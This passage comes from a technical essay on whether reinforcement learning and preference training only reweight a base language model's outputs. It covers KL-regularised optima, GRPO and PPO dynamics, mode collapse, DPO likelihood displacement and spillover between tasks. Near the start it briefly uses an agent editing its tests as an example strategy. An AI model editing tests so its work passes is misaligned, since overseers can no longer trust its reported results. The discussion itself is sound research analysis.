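Almost every long string is new. Wu and colleagues measured how well models predicted reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems that a model could solve only after training. The base model's perplexity was 1.41, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 71% per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token text has a probability of about one in 10¹⁴⁹. Training lowered the perplexity to 1.28, which raises the probability to only about one in 10¹⁰⁷, so even a model that now solves the problem will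 practically never write that particular solution.

The probability that the agent edits the tests is the sum of the probabilities of all the command sequences that do so. For a fixed prompt, a broader description therefore never makes a behavior less probable. The agent's exact commands may be new even if the base model edits the tests once in 5,000 samples and uses the broader strategy once in 100. This explains how Zhai and colleagues could report newly solved questions and old strategies in the same paper.

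Skills and characters complicate this pattern because they involve many prompts. A model that solves each of 20 puzzles half the time will solve all 20 in a single pass about once in a million tries. The model already produces each solution some of the time, but reliably solving the whole set may count as a new behavior. Within one conversation, a character can make a combination of responses more likely. If one in 1,000 continuations comes from a character who always refuses harmful requests, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is at least one in 1,000, however rarely the other characters refuse.

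### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Several papers replace the word "new" with a distinction between elicitation, which brings out something the model already had, and teaching or creation, which adds something.

Li and Liu base their definition of a new behavior on what a model can practically produce with limited sampling and computation. Behavior in a "basin" appears under ordinary sampling, while behavior in a "tail" appears only after many draws. They count training that strengthens either kind as elicitation. Behavior behind a "barrier" requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, and they associate reaching it with creation, usually through search, tools or rewards for partial progress. Behavior outside the base model's support has zero probability, so reweighting cannot produce it. They apply the same test to supervised fine-tuning, which can also create a capability if its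 demonstrations contain behavior the model would not have reached.

This requires researchers to specify how a gain arose, but Li and Liu offer no unique way to measure the boundary. The exact optimum doesn't depend on barriers, because it reweights the pretrained model's outputs by reward alone, whether the difficulty lies in one step or fifty. Barriers matter in a real training run because the model has to sample a success before training can reward it.

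*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends separating three effects of training: keeping rare correct solutions, making reliable ones more reliable, and discovering new ones. A single accuracy score combines these effects, and it can rise even when the trained model no longer solves some questions that the base model sometimes solved.

A more quantitative definition comes from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They measure how many bits of useful information a model absorbs from its training examples:

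EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term adds up the surprisal of each correct label, measured just before the model trains on that example. A label with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The second term is the finished model's average surprisal on fresh examples, multiplied by the number of training examples n. The difference is the excess description length, or EDL.

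Suppose two models start at 4 bits of surprise per label and finish at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. The first averages 3 bits over the first five examples and 0.5 bits from then on, so its EDL is 5 × (3 − 0.5) = 12.5 bits. The second improves slowly and averages 2.5 bits over all 1,000 examples, so its EDL is 1,000 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 2,000 bits. The two could have the same scores before and after training, but the first looks like elicitation and the second like teaching. A few examples can be enough when the model only has to identify which of its existing skills the task requires.

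Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall steadily during elicitation, but it may rise at first during teaching. Learning an answer format can obscure these patterns, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. In their experiments, teaching a model multiplication beforehand cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed what the model knew. *Bits That Count* reports the same broad pattern in arithmetic, reading, science and instruction following, where a single example was sometimes enough for a model to reach much of its best performance.

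*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trainable parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters cannot hold much new knowledge, so the gains more plausibly come from eliciting capabilities the model already had.

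*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) studies how short a program can be and still reach a given level of performance when it has access to the model. With pretrained models, strong performance could require programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. This could mean that post-training made an existing ability easier to reach, or that the ability was in the larger program rather than the pretrained model, since a gigabyte can store a great deal of teaching.

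These measures make novelty a matter of degree, which suits the evidence better than a yes-or-no verdict. Their use for the reweighting question is limited because Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning and left its extension to reinforcement learning for later work. EDL also depends on the training algorithm and doesn't identify the mechanism.

### Four cases

The table applies the seven criteria to four cases. In the first, a trained model reliably refuses a harmful request that the base model refuses half the time. In the second, it reliably solves a puzzle that the base model solves once in 10,000 tries. In the third, the model can already perform two operations, such as reversing a word and shifting its letters along the alphabet. Training includes chains of up to three operations, and the model then completes chains of eight. In the fourth, the model's written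 reasoning uses words in a sense that outside readers cannot follow.

| Criterion for "new" | Reliable refusal | Rare puzzle | Deeper composition | Private vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero base probability | Old | Old | Old | Old |
| Base probability below 1 in 1,000 | Old for one refusal, new for 20 in a row | New | New if errors make base successes rare enough | New if the base model rarely uses the words this way |
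| Prompting cannot produce it | Old if sample refusals are enough | New unless a hint works | Old if worked examples are enough | New unless a glossary in the prompt works |
| Filtering cannot produce it | Old | Old with about 30,000 draws | Old unless successes are too rare to find | New unless the filter can recognize the private meanings |
| New combination of known parts | Old | Old, since the base model sometimes finds it | New if the base model never chained them this far | New if familiar words take on new meanings |
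| New internal mechanism | Old if training triggers an existing mechanism | Old if existing steps only become more reliable | New if the network gains a general way to chain steps | New if the words support steps the base model lacked |
| New disposition | New as a default if it extends to unfamiliar requests | Old, since one puzzle shows no general tendency | New if it extends to other operations | New if the usage carries over to other tasks |

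The puzzle has the same base success rate in both rows, but it counts as new under the sampling threshold and old under filtering. In the vocabulary example, an unfamiliar word may stand for a familiar idea. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers trained a new word to represent a concept found in data, and the model could then describe the word in English. They tested these descriptions by giving them to the model in place of the word. If a plain description produces the same behavior, the word is just a new label for an idea the model already had.

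Each kind of evidence can test only some of these criteria. Repeated sampling from the base model tests the probability threshold and, with a checker, the filtering criterion, but it can never establish that a behavior has zero probability. Prompting experiments can show that a behavior was available, but a failure to elicit it doesn't show that it was absent. Training experiments in which researchers control what the model has seen are the best test of new combinations. Testing claims about mechanisms requires access to the network's internal activity before and after training. To test for a new disposition, researchers have to compare the base and trained models on the same prompts, in situations that the training did not cover.

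## Does real training reach the exact optimum?

The tilted posterior π∗ is a target. Developers release a network that has had a finite number of updates, each computed from a finite batch of sampled answers. Rearranging the identity J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π∗) shows how far that network is from the target:

KL(π ‖ π∗) = ( J(π∗) − J(π) ) / β

When β is small, a model that scores even slightly below the best possible value is far from π∗. At β = 0.001, for example, a shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to a divergence of 10 nats. So a reward curve that has flattened near its maximum is weak evidence that the model resembles a tilted base model.

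Some departures make the trained model narrower than π∗, so it gives substantial probability to fewer kinds of good answer. Others leave it wider than π∗, so it keeps more of the base model's behavior.

### Successes that training never samples

At β = 0.05, the exact optimum nearly always solves a question that the base model solves once in a million tries. But most reward training is on-policy, meaning that the current model generates the answers to be scored. If we draw 100,000 samples from the base model, there is about a 90% chance that none is correct, and it takes three million samples to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Until one appears, every answer earns 0, so training has no correct answer to reinforce. Training on other questions might raise the probability of a correct answer through the shared weights, but the tilting formula doesn't guarantee it.

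GRPO compares the attempts within a group, so a group where every attempt fails gives no signal about what to reinforce. With 16 attempts per group and a success rate of 1 in 100, about 15% of groups contain a success. At a success rate of 1 in a million, only about 1 group in 62,500 does.

Training would be slow to reinforce rare answers even if it could average over unlimited samples. In the simplest model of training, each answer has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Plain policy-gradient training changes the score of answer i at a rate of p_i · (r_i − r̄), where p_i is the answer's current probability, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the current average reward, so a rare answer's score rises very slowly. Making a success 10,000 times rarer adds only about 9 to the R/β required to reach a given success rate at the exact optimum, but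 it makes policy-gradient training take about 10,000 times as long.

A better algorithm can't always avoid the cost. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a lower bound for models of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β )

Here φ lists d numerical features of an answer, θ holds the trainable weights, and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. The algorithm may choose any θ, draw answers from the resulting model and ask for their rewards. The bound depends on the coverage coefficient C, which is the largest ratio π∗(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over all prompts and answers. C is roughly the number of base-model samples needed to find a high-reward answer by chance.

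The proof uses a problem with a single good answer, hidden from the algorithm. The algorithm can search for a θ that makes this answer likely, which takes a number of tries exponential in d, or it can draw about C answers from the base model. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and d is at least 1/β³, the number of samples needed is at least on the order of the smaller of C and exp(1/(2β)). An algorithm can avoid this bound only by requesting rewards for at least an eighth as many answers as there are possible answers. For the one-in-a-million question at β = 0.05, C is about a million and exp(1/(2β)) is about 22,000, so the proof shows that at least on the order of 22,000 samples are needed, while drawing from the base model takes about a million.

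The number of rewards can be much smaller than the number of samples. SpannerSampling, an algorithm proposed by Foster and colleagues, draws many answers from the base model but requests rewards only for those whose features differ enough from earlier ones. This matters when people supply the rewards, because sampling an answer costs less than having a person judge it.

But the lower bound describes a worst case, in which there are no easier successes on the way to the hidden answer. With an additional assumption about the form of π∗, Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step makes the computation needed depend on coverage of each token instead of coverage of whole answers. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. The model gets all 20 right about once in a million tries, but an algorithm that can restart from partial solutions and judge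 how promising they are only has to find, at each step, a continuation that the model produces half the time.

Training can run out of useful samples. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to obey explicit formatting instructions and then trained it on mathematics. Over the first 20 steps on mathematics, the share of problems with no correct answer in 32 attempts fell from 65.6% to 50.8%. The share with both correct and incorrect answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6%, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from. A model that fails a problem 32 times could still have a success rate of a few percent on it, and the exact optimum at β = 0.1 would raise that rate to nearly 100%. The evidence is limited because Wei and colleagues ran each configuration only once and observed this one for only 20 steps.

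On hard questions, then, the trained model is narrower than π∗ in that it lacks rare solutions that π∗ would produce routinely. But it also keeps wrong answers that π∗ would nearly eliminate.

### Weaker ties to the base model

Many recipes don't aim at π∗. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that with β = 0, the objective doesn't depend on the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. As β shrinks towards 0, π∗ approaches the base model conditioned on the highest reward it can reach, so equally good answers keep their relative probabilities. But when β is exactly 0, any mixture of top-scoring answers is optimal, including always giving the same one. The mixture a run produces then depends on its starting point and algorithm.

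Setting β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, to zero is now common. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that the GLM-5 recipe removed the penalty to speed up improvement and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use no reference model. He also describes TMax, a recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. In tests, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. He says recent methods for tool-using agents mostly limit drift from the model that generated the latest answers rather than from the original reference.

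A model trained without the penalty may still stay close to its starting point. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that when many solutions to a new task exist, on-policy training tends to reach ones close to the original model. With a right-or-wrong reward, the closest model with a perfect score is the base model conditioned on being correct, which is also the limit of π∗ as β falls to 0. This tendency may keep some runs without a penalty close to reweighting, but it doesn't guarantee where they end.

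Older recipes didn't always hold β constant either. The first RLHF paper on language models set a target divergence and let a controller change β by up to 2% per update. If such a run converged, it would reach the tilted distribution with the chosen divergence, and the reward and the base model would determine β.

PPO, the algorithm used in much early RLHF, limits each update by clipping. It compares each token's new probability with its probability under the model that generated the batch, and once the ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, it removes the incentive to push the ratio further. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample has exactly the same gradient as clipping. But that penalty applies to the distance between successive models, not the distance from the base model. Even if no token's probability could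 rise by more than 20% per update, a one-in-a-million token could still reach 50% after 72 updates. Clipping can therefore leave the model's distribution wider than π∗ for a while, but it doesn't hold the model near its starting point. When steps are very small, clipping has little effect because the ratio stays close to 1, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes.

Stopping early can act like a penalty. Suppose each update multiplied every answer's probability by exp(ηr), for a small step size η, and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. After t updates, the model would be proportional to π₀ · exp(tηr), which is the exact optimum for β = 1/(tη). With η = 0.01, stopping after 500 updates would give the optimum for β = 0.2, even with no penalty in the objective. Ordinary policy gradients follow a different path because they also multiply each answer's update by its current probability.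 Stopping early generally leaves a model more spread out than the optimum it was approaching, but it may not match the exact optimum for any β.

Some training code may even penalize the wrong divergence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, cite work suggesting that GRPO may have estimated KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of the intended KL(π ‖ π₀). The reversed penalty has a different optimum:

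π(y|x) = β · π₀(y|x) / ( Λ − r(x, y) )

The constant Λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. With a right-or-wrong reward and β = 0.05, this optimum raises the probability of success from one in a million to about 95%. It also reaches about 95% from one in a trillion, where the usual penalty reaches only 0.05%. The reversed penalty mainly penalizes abandoning the base model's answers, rather than adopting unlikely ones. The optimum leaves about 5% of the probability on wrong answers, so when success starts at one in a million, it is more spread out than π∗, which leaves 0.2%. The support theorem does not hold for this optimum, because it can give probability to high-reward answers outside the base model's support, though finding those answers would still require something other than sampling from the base model.

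### Resetting the reference

Resetting the reference to the current model lowers the effective β, as the tilting formula shows. If the first round converges, it produces a model π₁ proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so its optimum is

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

The scaling constant Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the proportions. Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent, and after n rounds

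π_n(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( n · r(x, y)/β ) / Z_n(x)

This is the exact optimum for a coefficient of β/n with the original reference. It is narrower than the optimum of a single round because it puts more probability on the highest-reward outputs. But resetting doesn't extend the exact support. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* notes that the KL divergence is finite only if the new model gives zero probability wherever its reference does.

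The derivation assumes that every round converges. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared resetting the reference with a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in round i. The schedule worked better than a fixed β but not as well as resets, so the schedule and resets cannot both have reached their shared optimum. The paper attributes the difference to resets keeping the model close to answers on which the reward model was reliable in the previous round.

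### Why trained models lose variety

Training often leaves a model with fewer kinds of answer, a problem known as mode collapse. A standard explanation is that training minimizes KL(π ‖ π∗), which heavily penalizes a model for producing answers that π∗ almost never gives. Suppose π∗ uses two styles equally often and produces garbled mixtures of them with a total probability of one in a million, but the network can't represent both styles cleanly. If the model uses only one style, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If it tries to use both and produces garbled mixtures half the time, the divergence is 6.2 nats. Minimizing the divergence therefore favors dropping one style, which leaves the trained model narrower than π∗.

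GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that this explains mode collapse in language models. That explanation works only if the network is too limited to match the target, and in their simulations a flexible model matched a target with two peaks whichever direction of KL they minimized. They argue instead that π∗ itself is often narrow. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by more than 10⁴³. When two answers earn equal reward, lowering β does not change their relative probability, so the rarer one stays rarer.

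Their test of this idea is less convincing. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. But the exact optimum, π∗, would have kept the base model's ratio of ones to twos. Unless the base model almost never produced 2, these runs became narrower than π∗, so a narrow target can't fully explain the collapse.

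Ordinary policy gradients can produce this extra narrowing. Suppose a question has two correct answers, with base probabilities of 30% and 10%, and one wrong answer with the other 60%. The exact optimum keeps the correct answers at 3:1. In the simple model with one score per answer and no penalty, the more common correct answer gets larger updates, so the ratio grows to about 8:1 by the time the model is right 90% of the time, and about 24:1 at 99%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximizing expected reward, and says the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage of common answers.

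A penalty's effect also depends on which divergence it measures. *Rate or Fate?* analyses a penalty that compares only the total probabilities of right and wrong answers. This penalty pulls those totals back towards the reference but has no effect on the proportions among correct answers. A penalty on the full distribution also resists changes in those proportions.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the reference model gives every action a nonzero probability, so does the exact optimum. The proof is correct, but it allows an action to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which is too low for the action to be sampled in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that every high-reward answer have a high probability.

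To meet that requirement, they change the reward. Their method, MARA, picks a likely good answer z from each batch and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β · ( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

The extra term cancels the difference in base probability, so the exact optimum gives all good answers equal probability. In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. The resulting distribution can be wider than the ordinary π∗, but it is still a reweighting of the base model.

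Loss of variety was much less obvious on a creative writing task with Qwen3-1.7B. The average number of distinct kinds of response was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after GRPO, a difference well within the margin of error. One version of MARA raised it to 4.62. The strong collapse on a two-answer task therefore doesn't show how much variety reward training removes elsewhere.

### Should the trained model match a conditional of the base model?

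These departures matter only if matching π∗ was a worthwhile aim. In the Alignment Forum discussion of Korbak's argument, Paul Christiano called closeness to the original distribution a hack. He valued the penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to remain accurate. He suggested that a developer who wants ten different answers should include diversity in the reward rather than rely on closeness to web text. Missing π∗ would then be harmless as long as the reward captured what the developer wanted.

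Evan Hubinger wanted to use language models as predictors, and he replied that RLHF should correspond to conditioning the base model. A model that earns a high reward without reaching the exact optimum may not match the base model's predictions under any condition, so the departures above weaken the case for his RLHF conditioning hypothesis.

Jacob Hilton expected the choice of method to matter little as long as training changed models only slightly. He said that PPO, with suitable settings, could do without the explicit KL penalty because it already limits how fast the model changes. Korbak replied that clipping and early stopping are implicit KL penalties, so the result still counts as updating a prior. That is reasonable for a short run, but a model limited at each step can still move far over many steps. Hilton expected much heavier optimization to bring a trade-off between exploring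 and exploiting known successes.

Korbak also thought that better exploration alone would not prevent collapse, because the optimum for reward without a penalty is collapsed. When another commenter asked about models that use search engines and other tools, Korbak said the answer depended on whether one wanted a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. For a decision-maker, settling on the best action may be the goal.

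### Can a model learn from its own samples?

A separate argument for the reweighting view is that a model's own samples contain no new information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* bases this argument on the data processing inequality, which implies that a reward model trained on human comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, and that generating more answers can't add any. The paper proves that training through a reward model has the same optimum as fitting the language model directly to the comparisons, under idealized assumptions including perfect optimization and reward models that can represent exactly the same preferences as the language models.

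Experiments didn't match this prediction. The paper trained models to summarize text with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and with an online version in which a reward model ranked fresh samples. Both versions used the same human comparisons, starting model and loss function. GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after ordinary DPO and 56.1% after online DPO. Online training that started from the ordinary DPO model reached 59.3%, with no new human feedback.

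The paper's best-supported explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple reward model is easier to learn from limited data than a policy for writing good answers. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models, so it needs less data. The paper finds less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others, but does not claim to have proven it.

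A model's behavior can change a great deal without any new information, because computation can turn information the model already has into an ability it lacked. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but someone who has just learned the rules can't find it.

The argument also doesn't directly apply when an external checker scores each answer, because the checker adds information, though often very little. A right-or-wrong result carries one bit if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds one time in a million, each result carries about 0.00002 bits on average, so gaining one bit takes roughly 47,000 checks.

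## How does parameter sharing change answers that were never rewarded?

Finding the exact optimum is a separate problem for each prompt. Training maximizes the average of J over the training prompts, and the formula for π∗(y|x) uses only the base probabilities and rewards for prompt x. A reward for solving an equation therefore has no effect on the optimal answer to a question about cooking. If the cooking question is outside the training set, it contributes nothing to the average, so every way of answering it is equally optimal. For this reason, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states the formula only for prompts that can appear in training.

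A real network uses one set of weights for all prompts. An update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of other answers, including answers to prompts that training never used. The tilting formula doesn't predict these changes.

### How an update reaches other answers

Suppose training takes a small step to make answer A to prompt x more likely. The gradient of log π(A|x) lists how much this log-probability would change with each weight, and the step adjusts every weight in proportion to its entry in that list. For a small step size η, the effect on answer B to another prompt x′ is

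Δ log π(B|x′) ≈ η · ⟨ ∇ log π(B|x′), ∇ log π(A|x) ⟩

The brackets mean multiplying matching entries of the two gradients and adding up the products. If the same weight changes favor both answers, the overlap is positive and B becomes more likely. If the changes that favor A work against B, the overlap is negative and B becomes less likely. If the two answers depend on entirely different weights, the overlap is zero and B's probability doesn't change.

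In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) use this kind of analysis to suggest a hypothesis for why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from its training answer to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies their framework to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. It uses an equation that splits the effect of an update into three parts: the push on each token's score at the training prompt, the degree to which shared weights pass that push on to another prompt, and the conversion of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The paper applies this equation only to the first token of an answer because whole answers are harder to analyze.

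### Three answers and one shared weight

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. A earns a reward of 1, B and C earn 0, and β is 0.2. The last column shows the best a model can do if it must multiply the probabilities of A and B by the same factor.

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Exact tilt | A and B tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1% | 60.0% | 10% |
| B | 0 | 1% | 0.4% | 10% |
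| C | 0 | 98% | 39.6% | 80% |

The tied model earns an average reward of 0.5 whenever it picks A or B, so its best policy multiplies the odds of the pair by exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12. This raises the odds from 2:98 to roughly 1:4. B becomes ten times as likely, even though it is never rewarded. The ratio of B to C rises from 1:98 to 1:8, whereas a tilt would have left it unchanged because B and C have equal rewards.

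The tied model's distribution is also the exact optimum for a different reward that gives 0.5 to both A and B. In effect, the shared weight moves half of A's reward to B.

Real networks have many weights that could separate A from B. As B became more common, training would sample it more often, give it no reward and lower its probability again. A long enough run could therefore undo the spillover on this prompt. If B answered a prompt outside the training set, training would never sample it for that prompt, so any correction would also have to come through shared weights.

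### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. Both answers can become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". The lost probability goes to other answers, which may never have appeared in the training data.

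The experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and call for a single-token reply. After supervised training on the preferred tokens, each run applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt, and each setting covered ten prompts. The table gives the preferred token's average probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
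|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |

The last case is harmless because the new answers mean the same as the old one. In the other cases, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

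The network represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and it scores a token highly when the two vectors align. Razin and colleagues prove that, when the network trains on a single pair of preferred and rejected tokens, the other tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align best with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

Suppose a single number measures how affirmative each token is: −2 for Never, −1 for No and 1 for Yes. No is 1 higher than Never, so training the model to prefer No to Never moves it in the affirmative direction. Two units of movement lower the logit of No by 2 and that of Never by 4, but raise that of Yes by 2. If the model started with No at 85%, Yes at 10% and Never at 5%, the probabilities become 13% for No, 86% for Yes and 0.1% for Never. This reduces the DPO loss because No is now 126 times as likely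 as Never instead of 17 times, but it also makes Yes the model's usual answer.

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers per request from each, and used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals. When both answers were refusals or neither was, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. If every refusal gets a higher reward than every non-refusal, the exact optimum can only raise the refusal rate, so these models moved in the opposite direction from the tilt.

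For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, much like No and Never. To measure this similarity for longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the network's internal vectors over all positions in each answer. Writing the two sums as h⁺ for the preferred answer and h⁻ for the rejected one, they define the score

CHES = ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

When models were trained on 512-pair subsets of a general preference dataset, subsets with higher similarity scores always produced larger falls in the preferred answers' probability. Two other measures of similarity, including the number of edits separating the answers, predicted little. The proof behind the score assumes that training can adjust each of the network's internal vectors directly. Real networks don't meet that assumption, so it matters that the score also worked in them. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with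 the lowest length-adjusted scores made the refusal rate rise instead of fall.

### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Ren and Sutherland use a related problem, the squeezing effect, to explain why running DPO for too long can make even the desired answers less likely. The effect comes from the half of the update that lowers the rejected answer's probability. If each answer had its own score, with no shared weights, a step against the rejected answer would raise every other answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely answer would gain the most.

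| Answer | Before | After one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 70% | 80.3% |
| Preferred answer | 20% | 13.9% |
| Another answer | 9% | 5.6% |
| Rejected answer | 1% | 0.2% |

The most likely answer gains ten percentage points, mostly from answers the step did not target, while the rejected answer loses less than one. An exact tilt against the rejected answer would have kept the other three in their original proportions to one another.

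Squeezing therefore doesn't require parameter sharing, although shared weights can spread it to other prompts. The result of the No and Never experiment does depend on sharing. When two single-token answers follow the same prompt, DPO's push towards the preferred answer exactly cancels the squeeze on the other tokens' scores, so if each token had a separate score, No could only have become more likely. Longer answers soon diverge, so the pushes at later positions no longer cancel.

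Later work suggests that squeezing depends on how hard training pushes against the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that process images and text when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". DPO makes smaller updates once the model separates a pair well, but the push against the rejected answer often remains too large. The paper attributes squeezing to this push rather than to preference optimization itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo and colleagues) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply. An optimizer that avoids sharp curvature improved DPO on three models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

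Reward training can have the same problem because GRPO also makes answers that score below average less likely, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes falling likelihoods in agents that learn to use search tools. The decline starts early and enlarges later updates until training becomes unstable. The paper recommends monitoring the likelihood of the agent's actions and whole runs as well as the reward, because reward alone may not reveal the problem.

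### When extrapolation finds a better answer

Moving probability to answers outside the data can also be useful. DPO's loss allows this because it only compares the two answers in each pair. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers 50% each and a third answer zero. A model that gives the first two 45% each and the third 10% has the same loss as the reference. Song and colleagues prove that a model can fit the rewards closely on every answer the reference covers and still have an infinite KL divergence from it. The support theorem therefore doesn't apply to every model DPO may return.

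Which unseen answers gain depends on how the model represents them. Song and colleagues analyze models that score each answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features. In their main example, the first answer has features [1, 0], the second [½, ½] and the third [0, 1]. The data include comparisons of only the first two. But the third answer's features are twice the second's minus the first's, so these comparisons also determine how much better or worse the third scores than the other two.

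Suppose all three start at one third, β is 0.2, and the comparisons show that the second answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the first's. The model infers that the third is better by another 0.5. The optimum for the inferred rewards gives the first answer 0.6%, the second 7.5% and the third 91.8%. The winner in the training data has become much less likely, and that is the right outcome if reward really does depend on the features in this way. (The rewards printed in the published proof seem to be in reverse order, since they make the unseen answer the worst of the three.)

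For training to generalize correctly to unseen answers, the answers in the data must vary in every feature direction that matters for the unseen ones, which Song and colleagues call global coverage with function approximation. The true reward must also follow the model's features. They simulated this with 100 answers, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 answers only. Both DPO and reward training made the best answer more likely, even though it was not in the data, and made the preferred answers in the data less likely. In a second simulation, each of 500 answers had its own score and the data covered half of them. DPO again made the unseen answers more likely on average, but the data contained no information about their quality.

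The shift from "No" to "Yes" is the same kind of extrapolation. "Never", "No" and "Yes" can lie along one direction, and a preference for "No" over "Never" is consistent with wanting either more affirmative replies or exactly "No". Because the comparison fits both interpretations, the network's existing features determine which one it learns.

More data from the model itself can limit the drift. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO and measured it on new answers from the current model, which need no human labels. On a summarization task, the penalty reduced a 2.8-billion-parameter model's divergence from 69 to 49. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 50.5% of the time, up from 44.4% with ordinary DPO.

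### From one task to another

To measure spillover between tasks, Wei and colleagues rewarded models only for correct answers to mathematics problems, then tested whether the models followed explicit instructions about format, length or wording. On the IFEval benchmark, Qwen3-8B-Base's average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first measure rose by 7.9 points and the second fell by 11.4.

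When models were rewarded for following instructions, they increasingly began their responses to mathematics problems with an answer instead of a derivation, and repeated sampling solved fewer competition problems. When Wei and colleagues controlled how the response opened, some openings made it easier to find a correct solution by sampling than others. The models therefore still had some of the ability to solve the problems, but training had made them less likely to begin in a way that used it.

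They also tried to protect mathematical skill with a KL penalty during later training on instructions. A coefficient of 0.12 largely preserved it but gave the smallest gains in instruction following, while weaker penalties only delayed the decline. GRPO applies the penalty to answers to the instruction prompts, so it must also have protected mathematical skill through shared weights. They ran each configuration once, so the exact numbers may not repeat, but the pattern after mathematics training appeared in both models and on two instruction benchmarks.

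### The coin-flip test

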